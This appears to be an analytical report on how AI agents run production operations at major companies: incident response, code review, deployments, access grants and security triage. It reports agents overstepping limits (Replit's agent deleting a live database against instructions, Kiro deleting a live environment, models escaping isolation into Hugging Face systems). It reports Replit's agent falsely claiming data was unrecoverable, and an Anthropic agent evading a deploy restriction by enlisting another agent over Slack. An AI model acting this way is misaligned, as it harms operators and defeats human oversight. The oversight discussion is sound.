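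The two engineers disagree about written lessons. Malhotra relies on them and permanently adds recurring ones to the investigation guide. Palcuie thinks each lesson fixes one mistake without fixing the underlying weakness. Both could be right about their own systems, since lessons help most when the same faults recur. Records of past incidents also had mixed results in Cloud-OpsBench.

Palcuie's "no" is more credible than Malhotra's account, because Palcuie was speaking against his employer's commercial interest, while Malhotra's article promotes a product. Palcuie's argument that his team is still hiring is weak, though, because a team whose service is growing fast might hire even if agents did half its work.

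### Codex at OpenAI

OpenAI's accounts of its own operations describe a widening range of tasks for Codex. In a 2025 document, OpenAI quoted a site reliability engineer who used Codex as little more than a good search tool when on call, pasting in an error trace and asking where to find the relevant login code.

By February 2026, the claims were larger. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for GPT‑5.3‑Codex. This work is like being on call, since an unnoticed fault can waste days of computation on an expensive cluster. OpenAI also says that during the launch the model itself was "dynamically scaling GPU clusters" (groups of the chips that run the models) to handle surges in traffic.

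The scaling claim is the closer of the two to autonomous operation, but it is hard to assess because OpenAI doesn't explain whether the model changed the number of chips itself, proposed changes for an engineer to approve, or adjusted the rules of an ordinary autoscaler. Autoscalers have added and removed servers by fixed rules for years, so the model may have contributed a lot or almost nothing. The announcement also doesn't give figures for how many faults Codex found or missed in the training run.

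OpenAI's engineers also used Codex to find out why a cache was underused. Codex's success isn't directly comparable with Claude's failure, because the engineers already knew the cache was the problem and asked Codex for the reason, whereas Claude had to work out for itself that the cache might be at fault.

The publication Every interviewed OpenAI's infrastructure teams for an article that was online by late July 2026. It opens with a data export that failed in the middle of the night. A coding agent on a researcher's laptop posted a message about the failure. The researcher and the on-call engineer, James Katz, were asleep, so the agent debugged the problem itself, reporting each step and changing its approach when it got stuck. By morning, it had delivered the data without anyone on Katz's team stepping in.

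No person took part in that work, which makes it the most autonomous case in any of these accounts. It was also a small case, since only one researcher needed the data and could wait until morning. The article doesn't make clear whether the agent repaired the export system or found another way to get the data out, in which case the next person's export may have failed too.

Katz's team had earlier written instructions that let Codex query the export system for approved users who don't know its query language. Within a couple of weeks, more than half of the system's use came through Codex. This saved the users work, but Katz had to deal with unusual cases and document parts of the system for the first time.

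His colleague Molly O'Connor used to be called to an incident, debug it and move on. Now she may also add what she learned to the instructions that all of OpenAI's Codex agents share, so that Codex can correct similar problems later. Emma Tang, who runs the team responsible for the data systems behind OpenAI's products, has a chat agent to answer routine questions from colleagues, such as which permission they need to change a table or why a data pipeline failed.

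People remain in charge of changes in at least one team, which works on OpenAI's internal data analysis agent. Team members look at every proposed change after a Codex reviewer has checked it, and they send extra agents to investigate the riskiest ones. This review is a lot of work because the volume of code is growing several-fold.

Tang hopes agents will one day watch live systems around the clock and isolate faults before they spread. She also imagines infrastructure with enough judgement to block an unsafe action that every earlier check had approved. Google's Actus already blocks or holds back some actions, but it uses fixed rules. On this evidence, OpenAI's data teams were using agents heavily in the summer of 2026 for individual investigations and code review, but did not yet rely on them to monitor the systems continuously.

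### A scheduling rule written by an agent

Google has on-call agents, including AI Operator. Its AI laboratory has also used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that designs algorithms, to change how the company's clusters run. One of the problems AlphaEvolve worked on was how Borg assigns programs to machines. A poor assignment wastes capacity, for example by leaving a machine with plenty of free memory but no processor time for a program that could use that memory.

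AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for improving these assignments. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in production for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, equivalent to seven machines in every 1,000. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent's algorithms as deployed across critical parts of the company's infrastructure.

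This work doesn't fit the autonomy levels, which grade how an agent handles a task each time it comes up. AlphaEvolve produced the rule once, and Borg has applied it ever since. The rule is ordinary automation like that Google has used for decades, and engineers can read and test it before they rely on it. A count of the incidents that agents handle would leave out this work, even though it affects far more machines than most incidents do.

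### What the agents have permission to do

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) says the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. This is strong evidence that the company's attitude has changed, but it doesn't show how much operations work Claude does, since an agent that only edits code or runs experiments may also have enough access to break something.

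Agents have caused disruption at both Anthropic and OpenAI. An agent on one of Anthropic's most sensitive clusters deleted other jobs, apparently by accident, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while following routine instructions.

The clearest limit is on access control. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed whether Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, might act against Anthropic's interests. Anthropic was using the model widely in research, model training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could work as an autonomous agent and use computing resources, but it had no permission to manage access controls, so people or other software provisioned access even where the model did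 much of the technical work.

The restriction on granting permissions matters more than most, because an agent that can grant them could remove its other limits. But Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview still had the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions considered in the assessment, and that limited permissions alone could not rule them out. It also described the model as highly capable but not fully reliable on tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, and reliable only on a smaller set of simpler tasks.

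## Deployment and infrastructure changes in production, and the outages that followed some of them

Most of Google's outages follow changes to live systems, so an agent that writes or releases changes can cause incidents that other agents then investigate. By mid-2026, agents wrote most of the new code at Anthropic and had begun to review it. The harm a bad change does depends largely on which checks it must pass before it reaches users and whether the agent can bypass them.

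### From proposal to rollback

A change usually begins as a pull request (Google calls it a changelist), a set of edits the author asks colleagues to accept into the shared code. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic can't trace every line and the rest includes files that ordinary programs generate.

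An alert can also prompt an agent to propose a change. AWS reports that its operations agent at the property site Property Finder takes 14 minutes to get from an alert to a pull request with a fix, including the diagnosis, the ticket and the call to the engineer. AWS compares this with the two to three days the company used to need "for detection alone", but the 14 minutes start after detection, so the two figures measure different stages. When an alert starts the agent, no engineer decides whether to submit the proposed change, as they could if they had asked for it themselves.

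Automatic tests come next, and a change that fails them goes no further. Agents now write some of these tests. The AWS agent reads a change, works out what needs testing, then generates tests and runs them against a working copy of the application. Papapanagiotou and colleagues insist that the agent that writes the code be kept separate from the one that writes the tests or reviews the result. If one agent did both and misunderstood the requirement, its test would repeat the misunderstanding and the faulty code would pass.

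At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Every change must also have a named human owner, receive an approval and pass the same set of tests. The rule doesn't specify that the approver must be a person, but Anthropic says elsewhere that human review has become a bottleneck, so people must still be approving a good part of the changes.

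During a staged release, fixed rules can stop a new version if errors jump, and at Anthropic an agent raises and lowers the traffic behind feature flags. The AWS agent does less. Before a release, it can recommend putting risky code behind a flag. During an incident, it can read the state of the flags in LaunchDarkly, a product for managing them, and AWS says it then recommends how to contain the damage. Google expects the usual waiting times between stages to become a bottleneck and plans automatic checks that would judge a release much faster. However, some faults take time to appear. The connection leak in the invented login service took hours to cause any errors, so a faster check would have had to notice the slow rise in open connections.

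Rollback is the last safeguard, and it removes more changes as deployments become more frequent. If a service receives ten changes a day and a fault takes two days to surface, going back to the last good version removes 20 changes. At four times the pace, it removes 80, some of which may be security patches. Google calls this the Intervening Pull Request Problem and proposes relying more on feature flags, which disable only the faulty code, and on "fix-forward", in which an AI system writes and deploys a small patch on top of the existing changes.

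The main advantage of a rollback is that it works even when nobody understands the bug. Fixing forward lacks that advantage because the patch has to be correct, and the agents in SRE-Marathon often applied the wrong remedy even when they had found the faulty service.

### How fast the volume of code is growing

| What grew | By how much | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Measurement, second quarter of 2026 |
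| Anthropic researchers' output, in their own estimate | 4 times | Median of a poll of 130 people, March 2026 |
| Changelists at Google | 4 times | Target |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) on GitHub, the largest host of code | About 14 times the 2025 total | Projection from one weekly rate in mid-2026 |

Anthropic gives two baselines for its eightfold figure, 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. The choice of baseline probably matters little, since output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

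Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, tried to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff get done because of coding agents (Kwa 2026). Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the eightfold increase in code can't mean an eightfold increase in research. If each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents more than double research output in every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. For operations, though, productivity matters less than the volume of changes, because each extra change needs review and can break something whether or not it was worth making.

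Google's fourfold figure is a goal, and the white paper doesn't report how close the company has come to it. The figure also refers to the number of changes, while Anthropic counts lines of code. An engineer could merge eight times as many lines in the same number of pull requests, which would make each pull request harder to read without adding any releases.

Not all the extra code adds work for the people who run the systems. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have done it without an agent.

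### Google's argument against reading every line

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that line-by-line review becomes unworkable when the amount of code grows four- to tenfold. The number of reviewers doesn't grow with the code, so an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' changes would need four to ten hours. Reviewers get tired and approve changes they haven't read, and review stops working as a safeguard.

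Other companies describe the same problem. AWS writes that teams under pressure approve changes without examining them thoroughly. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers the approve-or-reject model broken because people are inconsistent. AWS has a related product to sell, but Microsoft's phishing trial also found that analysts often accepted the agent's verdict when it had wrongly cleared a malicious email.

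Google wants people to review designs, intentions and policies instead. An engineer and an AI system write a detailed specification together. An agent writes the code only after the engineer approves that specification. Separate agents and automated tests check that the code meets the specification.

This puts people where their judgement is probably most useful, but they can still miss problems. A specification for a login service is unlikely to mention that the program must return its database connections, so approving it would not have prevented the leak in version 8.2. If agents help to write four times as many specifications, engineers may also start to approve them unread. A compromise is to have people read the code only where a mistake would do serious harm, which requires a person or program to judge the risk correctly. The OpenAI team behind the internal data analysis agent does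 roughly this by giving the riskiest changes extra scrutiny.

### Agents that give a verdict on each change

In June 2026, AWS (2026) released a preview of a feature in which its operations agent reviews each change and recommends "BLOCK", "Proceed with Caution" or "Safe to Release". The agent looks for code in other repositories that the change would break, and checks the change against rules that the customer writes in plain language. It then reports the risky lines and suggests what to do about them.

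Deriv, an online broker with more than three million customers, runs the review on every pull request in its engineering organisation. In a testimonial published by AWS, two of its engineers say a verdict now takes minutes, while the old review took hours and sometimes a full day. In one recent review, the agent found a missing database permission that would have caused a silent failure in production, and a memory leak in a long-running program. A tired reviewer might overlook either problem. A slow leak can also get through a staged release, since it does no harm in the first hours.

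The testimonial doesn't give the number of changes the agent blocked, how many of those blocks were mistaken, or how many changes with a "SAFE" verdict later caused trouble, so readers can't tell how good the verdicts are. It's also unclear whether a "BLOCK" prevents a merge at Deriv or only warns the engineer. AWS's system still requires human approval, according to InfoQ (2026). But if engineers treat "SAFE" the way the analysts in the phishing trial treated "not malicious", the agent will in effect decide on most changes.

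Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service, before they reached production. All of these bugs had got past the checks Anthropic used at the time, so a third is a respectable result. But Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged, so the result doesn't show how well it distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones.

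A third is also small beside the growth in code. Opinions differ among Anthropic's staff, but many think Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. With equal quality, eight times the code brings about eight times the bugs. If the automated reviewer removed a third of them and everything else stayed the same, more than five times as many as before would still reach production:

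8 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 5.3

The real increase is probably smaller, because some of the new code is tests, experiments and repairs. The calculation still suggests why Anthropic needs agents to respond to failures as well as review code.

### Infrastructure code

Anthropic's 80% covers all the code it merges to production, without separating infrastructure code (the files that describe servers, networks and permissions) from product code. Google's target also combines all changes. Neither figure therefore gives the share of infrastructure code that agents write or the share they apply.

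In most of the examples that companies have published, a person reviews what the agent writes before it is applied. In AWS's setup with a coding agent, for instance, a developer approves each edit. AWS's release review also checks that permissions and network settings follow good practice in changes written for CloudFormation, its infrastructure-as-code tool. The review covers people's changes as well, so it isn't evidence of how many CloudFormation files agents write.

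Agents have taken on more of the work in rehearsals. Applied Data Finance, an American lender, regularly runs disaster-recovery drills on AWS. Several engineers used to watch each drill. Now one engineer starts it with a click, and an agent checks readiness, makes decisions during the drill, looks for anomalies and writes the summary. The company says this cut the length of a drill from two and a half hours to 1 hour 42 minutes. Drills are a favourable case for agents because engineers lay out the steps in advance and can choose a quiet time.

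One example from Anthropic is closer to live administration. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with only a few lines of explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say who applied the fix to all the jobs.

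### The Kiro outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, stopped working for 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage two months later. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report, Kiro decided it was best to delete the environment and rebuild it.

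Deleting and recreating a broken test environment is reasonable, and infrastructure-as-code tools routinely do the same with resources they can't alter in place. On a live system, it means an outage until the rebuild is finished. Kiro apparently acted on the environment directly. If so, the change bypassed pull request review and canary testing.

The Financial Times found that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the engineer's permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. Google forbids this arrangement and warns in its white paper that one bad prompt to an agent with a developer's standing permissions could take down serving infrastructure worldwide.

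Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. The company said that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

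The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Amazon's reply doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper also reported the excessive permissions. The outage required both a role that allowed the deletion and a decision to delete, but Amazon counts only the role as the cause. Its argument is sound as far as prevention goes. Google's rule is similar: the tools beneath an agent should be unable to take down production, whether a person or an agent calls them. But a person with the same permissions might well have chosen a smaller repair, so the agent may still have made a difference.

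Accounts of a second outage conflict. Several employees told the Financial Times about one that involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools, and a senior employee called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first said the second incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's statements could both be true if the event affected an internal system or another part of the company.

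No outside investigator has settled these questions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both accounts and qualifies nearly every detail with "reportedly". It lists AI as the main cause, but software assigned that label from news reports, so the label adds no evidence.

After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production. Amazon confirms this, so it is the best-established fact about the incident. Although Amazon considered AI irrelevant to the outage, it decided that one engineer with an agent should no longer be able to make such a change alone.

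### The Replit deletion of July 2025

A smaller case is better documented because the customer published it as it happened and the company admitted it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it.

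Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. That addresses the main weakness, which was that Lemkin's freeze existed only as an instruction to a language model and no software enforced it. The case involved one person's project rather than a company's cluster, so it is weak evidence of how large operators work. It does show that a permission check alone doesn't remove the danger of false reports from an agent. Replit's agent wrongly said the damage was irreversible, and an engineer who believed it would have given up on the data.

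### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. In the worst, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the website's infrastructure, then told staff that the site's availability had not been good and devoted part of a weekly meeting to the outages.

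The Financial Times obtained the briefing for that meeting. It described a trend of incidents over several months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each had widespread effects, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the newspaper, reports that as a remedy, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), also citing the Financial Times, reports that the reference to AI disappeared from the document before the meeting.

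Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In the one that involved AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The blogger Quinn (2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*) dates this rebuttal to 11 March, three weeks after the one about Kiro.

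The statement that "none involved AI-written code" does not rule out AI-assisted changes, such as an engineer changing a setting because an AI tool advised it. Amazon says that the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error spread too far. As with Kiro, it blames the missing safeguard and does not say what prompted the mistake.

The wiki incident matters more than the dispute over wording. If Amazon's account is right, the tool only gave advice and a person made the change, which is L1 on Google's scale. Keeping the agent away from the live system didn't prevent the outage, because the engineer trusted its wrong answer, which came from outdated documentation. The operations agents at Google, Microsoft and Amazon all read similar written guides.

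Amazon did tighten its rules in some form. Treadwell wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of the shop, according to internal documents that CNBC obtained. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on other internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of the most important systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. Because a rule like that covers every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully deny that it had imposed new approvals on AI users in particular.

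| Reported rule | Where it applied | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review for access to production | AWS | Amazon's own statement |
| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes | Retail site | Financial Times report; Amazon denies it |
| Two reviews and written documentation for 90 days | 335 critical retail systems | Business Insider report on internal documents |

The sign-off rule is probably not in force now, if it ever was. Amazon denied it within days, and a 90-day reset that began in March would have ended in June. In October 2026, Amazon published a memo to its engineers with a quite different emphasis, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). Terkowitz urges anyone who hasn't yet taken up AI to do so as soon as possible and says that engineers are best measured by long-term results. Terkowitz also concedes that Amazon has sometimes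 measured the use of AI tools or the number of code changes instead, and that turning such measures into targets could make its systems more complex. Amazon has not announced an end to the peer review for production access at AWS.

### Whether agents fail more often than people

These cases show that by the second half of 2025 agents could already delete live systems, both at a large cloud company and on a hobbyist's platform. The usual checks were missing or optional when they did.

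Outage reports alone don't show whether agents make mistakes more often than people, because that comparison also requires the number of changes each made. If agents at a hypothetical company made 8,000 changes in a month and caused eight outages, while people made 1,000 changes and caused two, agents would account for 80% of the outages. Journalists would have four times as many agent-caused outages to report, even though the agents' rate of one outage per 1,000 changes would be half the human rate of one per 500.

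Once most engineers work with AI tools, most outages that follow a change will involve those tools in some way, even if the tools are harmless. Amazon's management set a goal for 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in the same months, between October 2025 and January 2026, and the loss of experienced people might have made the retail site less reliable with or without AI.

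Even a correct failure rate would make agents look safer than they are if companies give them the easy changes. A rate that counts all outages equally also gives a stalled cost report in one Chinese region the same weight as a collapse of the whole cloud. The largest AWS outage of autumn 2025 involved no AI agent. In October, two automatic processes that manage internet addresses interfered with each other and erased the address of DynamoDB, a database service on which much of AWS depends. The outage disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Venmo and others for about 15 hours. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, uses it to warn against blaming every failure on a language model.

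Amazon has said it has no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. It has not published the counts needed to check this, and it would have no such evidence if it had never compared error rates with and without the tools. Anthropic may be in the best position to compare how often Claude's code and human-written code fail, because it already records which merged lines Claude wrote and has traced past incidents on claude.ai to the bugs that caused them.

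## Access provisioning and security operations in production

The Kiro outage happened because an agent decided to delete a live environment and a role permitted the deletion. Security administrators control such roles and watch for people and programs that abuse them. Companies now use agents for both jobs, but give them more freedom to sort security alerts than to grant permissions. One possible reason is that a wrongly granted permission is harder to notice and undo than a wrongly closed alert, though the evidence for this is mixed.

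### The steps of a grant

Suppose an analyst needs a restricted table of customer payments to trace a billing error. She requests access and gives a reason, and the table's owner approves or refuses. If the owner approves, a time limit should end her access when the work is done. Every few months, a reviewer checks who still has access, and an administrator or a program removes any access that nobody needs.

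Fixed rules can handle ordinary access decisions. For example, a new member of the billing team can get the team's usual permissions on the first day without anyone making a decision. Rules do badly when the right permissions depend on what someone is working on, and companies have tried agents for these cases.

### Data requests at Meta

Meta (2025) describes two agents that manage access to its data warehouse, the central store for the company's analysis and AI work. One acts for the person who wants data and the other for the team that owns it.

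The user's agent first tries to make the request unnecessary, and may suggest an unrestricted table or rewrite the query to leave out the restricted columns. If the user still needs the data, the agent drafts a request, which the owner's agent handles according to the team's written procedure. A person oversees these requests. Another part of the owner's agent sets up access rules for the team in advance, but Meta doesn't say whether anyone has to approve them.

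For small samples of data, the agents can decide without a person. Suppose a data pipeline fails at midnight and the engineer on call queries a restricted table. Her agent infers from her recent activity that she is repairing the pipeline. The data owner's agent reads the table's description and the owner's procedure, and a language model decides whether to allow the query. Fixed rules then check that decision against a separate calculation of the risk. Each employee also has a daily limit based on how much data they usually read, which restricts how much a series of wrong decisions can expose.

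Within those limits, the system works at L3 on Google's scale. Meta tests it daily on past requests but does not report the results, the number of previews, or how often owners disagree with the agent. Meta's account is more than a year old, and at the time the company expected the agents that draft full requests to become more autonomous.

### Sign-in policies at Microsoft

Microsoft's Conditional Access agent, which made administrators faster and more accurate in the company's own trial, works on sign-in rules rather than individual access grants. It checks daily for new users and applications that no policy covers. It can suggest a policy or create one in report-only mode, which records whom the policy would have blocked without blocking anyone.

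Microsoft has made the default for its Conditional Access Optimization Agent stricter. In January 2026, the agent could create report-only policies by default, according to Microsoft. By June, it could create policies only if a customer switched that ability on, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*. Under either default, an administrator has to turn a policy on before it blocks anyone.

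Customers can also connect the agent to ServiceNow, a system for managing requests and changes. The agent files each suggestion as a change request and can implement it automatically once someone approves it. This is L2, but it is unclear which changes it covers, because the permissions Microsoft lists for the agent's own identity let it create report-only policies but not edit active ones.

To introduce a policy gradually, the agent divides the company's user groups into five phases, starting with those it expects the policy to disrupt least. An administrator starts the rollout and each later phase. If the policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins, the software automatically returns it to report-only mode, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout*. A policy that wrongly blocks 8% of sign-ins would stay in force until an administrator intervened.

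The agent has more freedom in campaigns to introduce passkeys, a form of login that fake websites can't steal. According to Microsoft's *Deploy passkey adoption campaigns with the Conditional Access Optimization Agent (Preview)*, after an administrator starts a campaign, the agent checks progress daily, sends reminders and moves each user to the next stage. It eventually adds users to a group covered by a policy that requires a passkey or a similarly secure method to sign in. The policy starts in report-only mode, but if an administrator turns it on during the campaign, the agent's later additions presumably take effect without further approval.

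| Function | What the agent does | What an administrator does |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | Recommends it, or stages it if the customer allows that | Turns it on |
| Phased rollout | Plans five phases and monitors them | Starts each phase |
| Passkey campaign | Moves users through the stages | Starts the campaign and turns on the policy |

Microsoft's guides to these functions contain no usage figures, so they don't show how many customers let the agent stage policies or how many of its suggestions administrators accept.

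### The access review agent that Microsoft withdrew

Microsoft also built an agent for the review step. It recommended whether each person should keep their access to a group or application, and a reviewer discussed the recommendation with it in a Teams chat before deciding. A fixed scoring formula produced the recommendation, based on factors such as whether the person had signed in, left the company or recently changed jobs. The language model only explained the result and answered questions.

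Microsoft removed the preview on 27 March 2026, citing customer feedback, and decided not to release the agent. Microsoft didn't explain in its public notice what customers disliked. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that agents can't review access, especially since this one didn't support reviews with more than 35 decisions or reviews of the most powerful permissions, such as administrator roles.

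Microsoft's ordinary access reviews still use fixed rules. They count users as inactive if they haven't signed in for 30 days, which helps reviewers decide whose access to remove. After a reviewer denies access, Microsoft can remove it automatically without an agent, but a person still makes the decision.

### Single permissions for coding agents at OpenAI

At OpenAI, an agent approves some requests from other agents. Codex normally works in a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and which networks it can reach. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, it can send the planned action and the recent context to a second agent. That agent can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation, according to OpenAI (2026). Separate fixed rules block some commands and let Codex run others without asking, such as reading the state of a Kubernetes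 cluster.

This does delegate approval, but each decision covers a single action, whereas an employee's access to a database may last for months. OpenAI gives no count of approvals or mistakes.

In an undated job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, OpenAI seeks someone to make routine access automatic and sensitive access time-bound for its employees. OpenAI has published no results for this goal, and the advertisement doesn't specify whether agents or fixed rules would approve routine requests.

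### From alert to recovery

Security operations start with an alert, such as one that an employee's account has signed in from a new country and begun to download files. During triage, an analyst decides whether this looks like an attack or a business trip. If it looks like an attack, she investigates how the intruder got in and what else they reached. Containment stops the attack from spreading, for instance by disabling the account or isolating a laptop from the network. During recovery, the team replaces stolen passwords, repairs or rebuilds affected machines and fixes the weakness that let the intruder in.

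Agents do the most work at the start of this sequence. Google sells a triage and investigation agent that gathers evidence, decodes disguised scripts and gives a verdict with an explanation. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google reported that the agent had processed more than 5 million alerts in the past year. That is about 13,700 a day, presumably across many customers. The figure includes every alert the agent processed, whether or not it judged the alert correctly. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* gives the time for a typical analysis as 60 seconds, compared with 30 minutes by hand.

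Google's descriptions of who makes the final decision vary. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* says that a person makes it. But Google Cloud also offers a preview feature that puts the agent inside automated workflows, where its verdicts can help automate decisions and the closing of alerts. If a workflow closes every alert that the agent calls harmless, the agent has in effect made the decision, even if it has no permission to close alerts itself.

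Microsoft's phishing agent already closes emails that it classifies as harmless. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails in a week, which Bono considers realistic for a large company, and 120 of them are malicious. At the detection rates estimated from Microsoft's trial, the company would miss about 36 malicious emails with the agent and 25 without it, but with the agent analysts would read 120 emails instead of 1,000. Whether the extra misses are acceptable depends on how analysts use the time they save.

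### Anthropic's security team

The AI developers have published more detail about their own teams. At Anthropic, a system called CLUE (Claude Looks Up Evidence) first triages every security alert. It searches Slack messages, internal documents, code and data to check, for example, whether a strange configuration change was planned maintenance. It then labels the alert as a false positive, a true positive, malicious or expected behaviour, and adds a confidence score.

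Anthropic (2026) reports that false positives fell from roughly one in three alerts to 7%, presumably counting only the alerts that reach analysts. If so, CLUE filters out most false alerts. With 300 alerts, 100 of them false, it would have to remove about 85 of the false ones and none of the real ones to reach 7%. But the figure doesn't show whether CLUE also dismissed real attacks, because an agent that forwarded only the most obvious attacks would also have a low false positive rate.

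Anthropic says accuracy is harder to measure than speed. The team reviews CLUE's labels and tracks disagreements, but was still working out how often Claude catches something analysts would miss, and the reverse.

The figures for time saved need similar care. In 30 days, CLUE made about 27,000 tool calls, including roughly 12,000 database queries, work that Anthropic estimates would have taken people 1,870 hours. CLUE averages 25 tool calls per session, which implies about 1,080 sessions and 1.7 hours of human work in each, a plausible time for an investigation by hand. However, Anthropic says that CLUE runs far more queries than an analyst reasonably could, and that its team previously had no time to investigate weaker signals. Much of the 1,870 hours is therefore work that nobody would have done, so the benefit may be wider coverage more than saved labour.

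CLUE can also check how people have used their access. In a demonstration, the team asked it whether, in the previous two months, three contractors had opened documents they shouldn't have. CLUE produced a summary in minutes, compared with at least half a day by hand. *Autonomous Policy Validation* (Huang, 2026) describes agents that Meta's security team has built for a related task, investigating possible breaches of its policy on access to user data.

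### OpenAI's security team

AI also triages almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person gets involved, according to *The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 post by company co-founder Brockman. OpenAI is increasingly connecting these alerts to "bounded automated responses", while people remain responsible for the highest-impact decisions. Brockman gives no error rate and doesn't list the automated responses, so it is unclear whether agents at OpenAI may isolate a machine or disable an account.

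Brockman advises other companies to start much more cautiously. An agent should first review resolved alerts with read-only access while a person makes every decision. Later it can triage live alerts, and only after that close narrowly defined false positives by itself. This order is sensible because the team already knows the outcomes of the resolved alerts and can check the agent's answers against them.

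OpenAI described one of its triage agents in more detail in May. When security software reports that Codex has done something unusual on an employee's computer, the agent reads the user's original request, the commands Codex ran and the approvals it received. It passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the behaviour was expected, an honest mistake or a reason to escalate.

### Containment and recovery

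Some security products can already act to contain an attack without waiting for approval. CrowdStrike's *New Claude Integration Brings Audit Data into the Falcon Platform* describes workflows that can start containment automatically in high-confidence cases. Customers define the policies that trigger these workflows, so the final step may be a fixed rule rather than an AI decision. CrowdStrike is describing its own product, and its statement shows that automatic containment is possible, but not how often customers use it.

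Automated monitoring at OpenAI pages researchers and security engineers about possible misbehaviour by the company's own models. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI adopted this rule after an incident in July 2026 in which models under evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. People still carry out the pause, but OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases.

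Anthropic's production alert agent can read production logs, write new documents and post in company channels. It finds the cause of a bug and sometimes writes a fix, but Anthropic doesn't let it deploy one. After a model upgrade, the agent got around part of this limit by asking another Claude agent over Slack to push a fix. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, writes that a human review stopped the change. He concludes that an agent's limits have to take into account its access to other agents.

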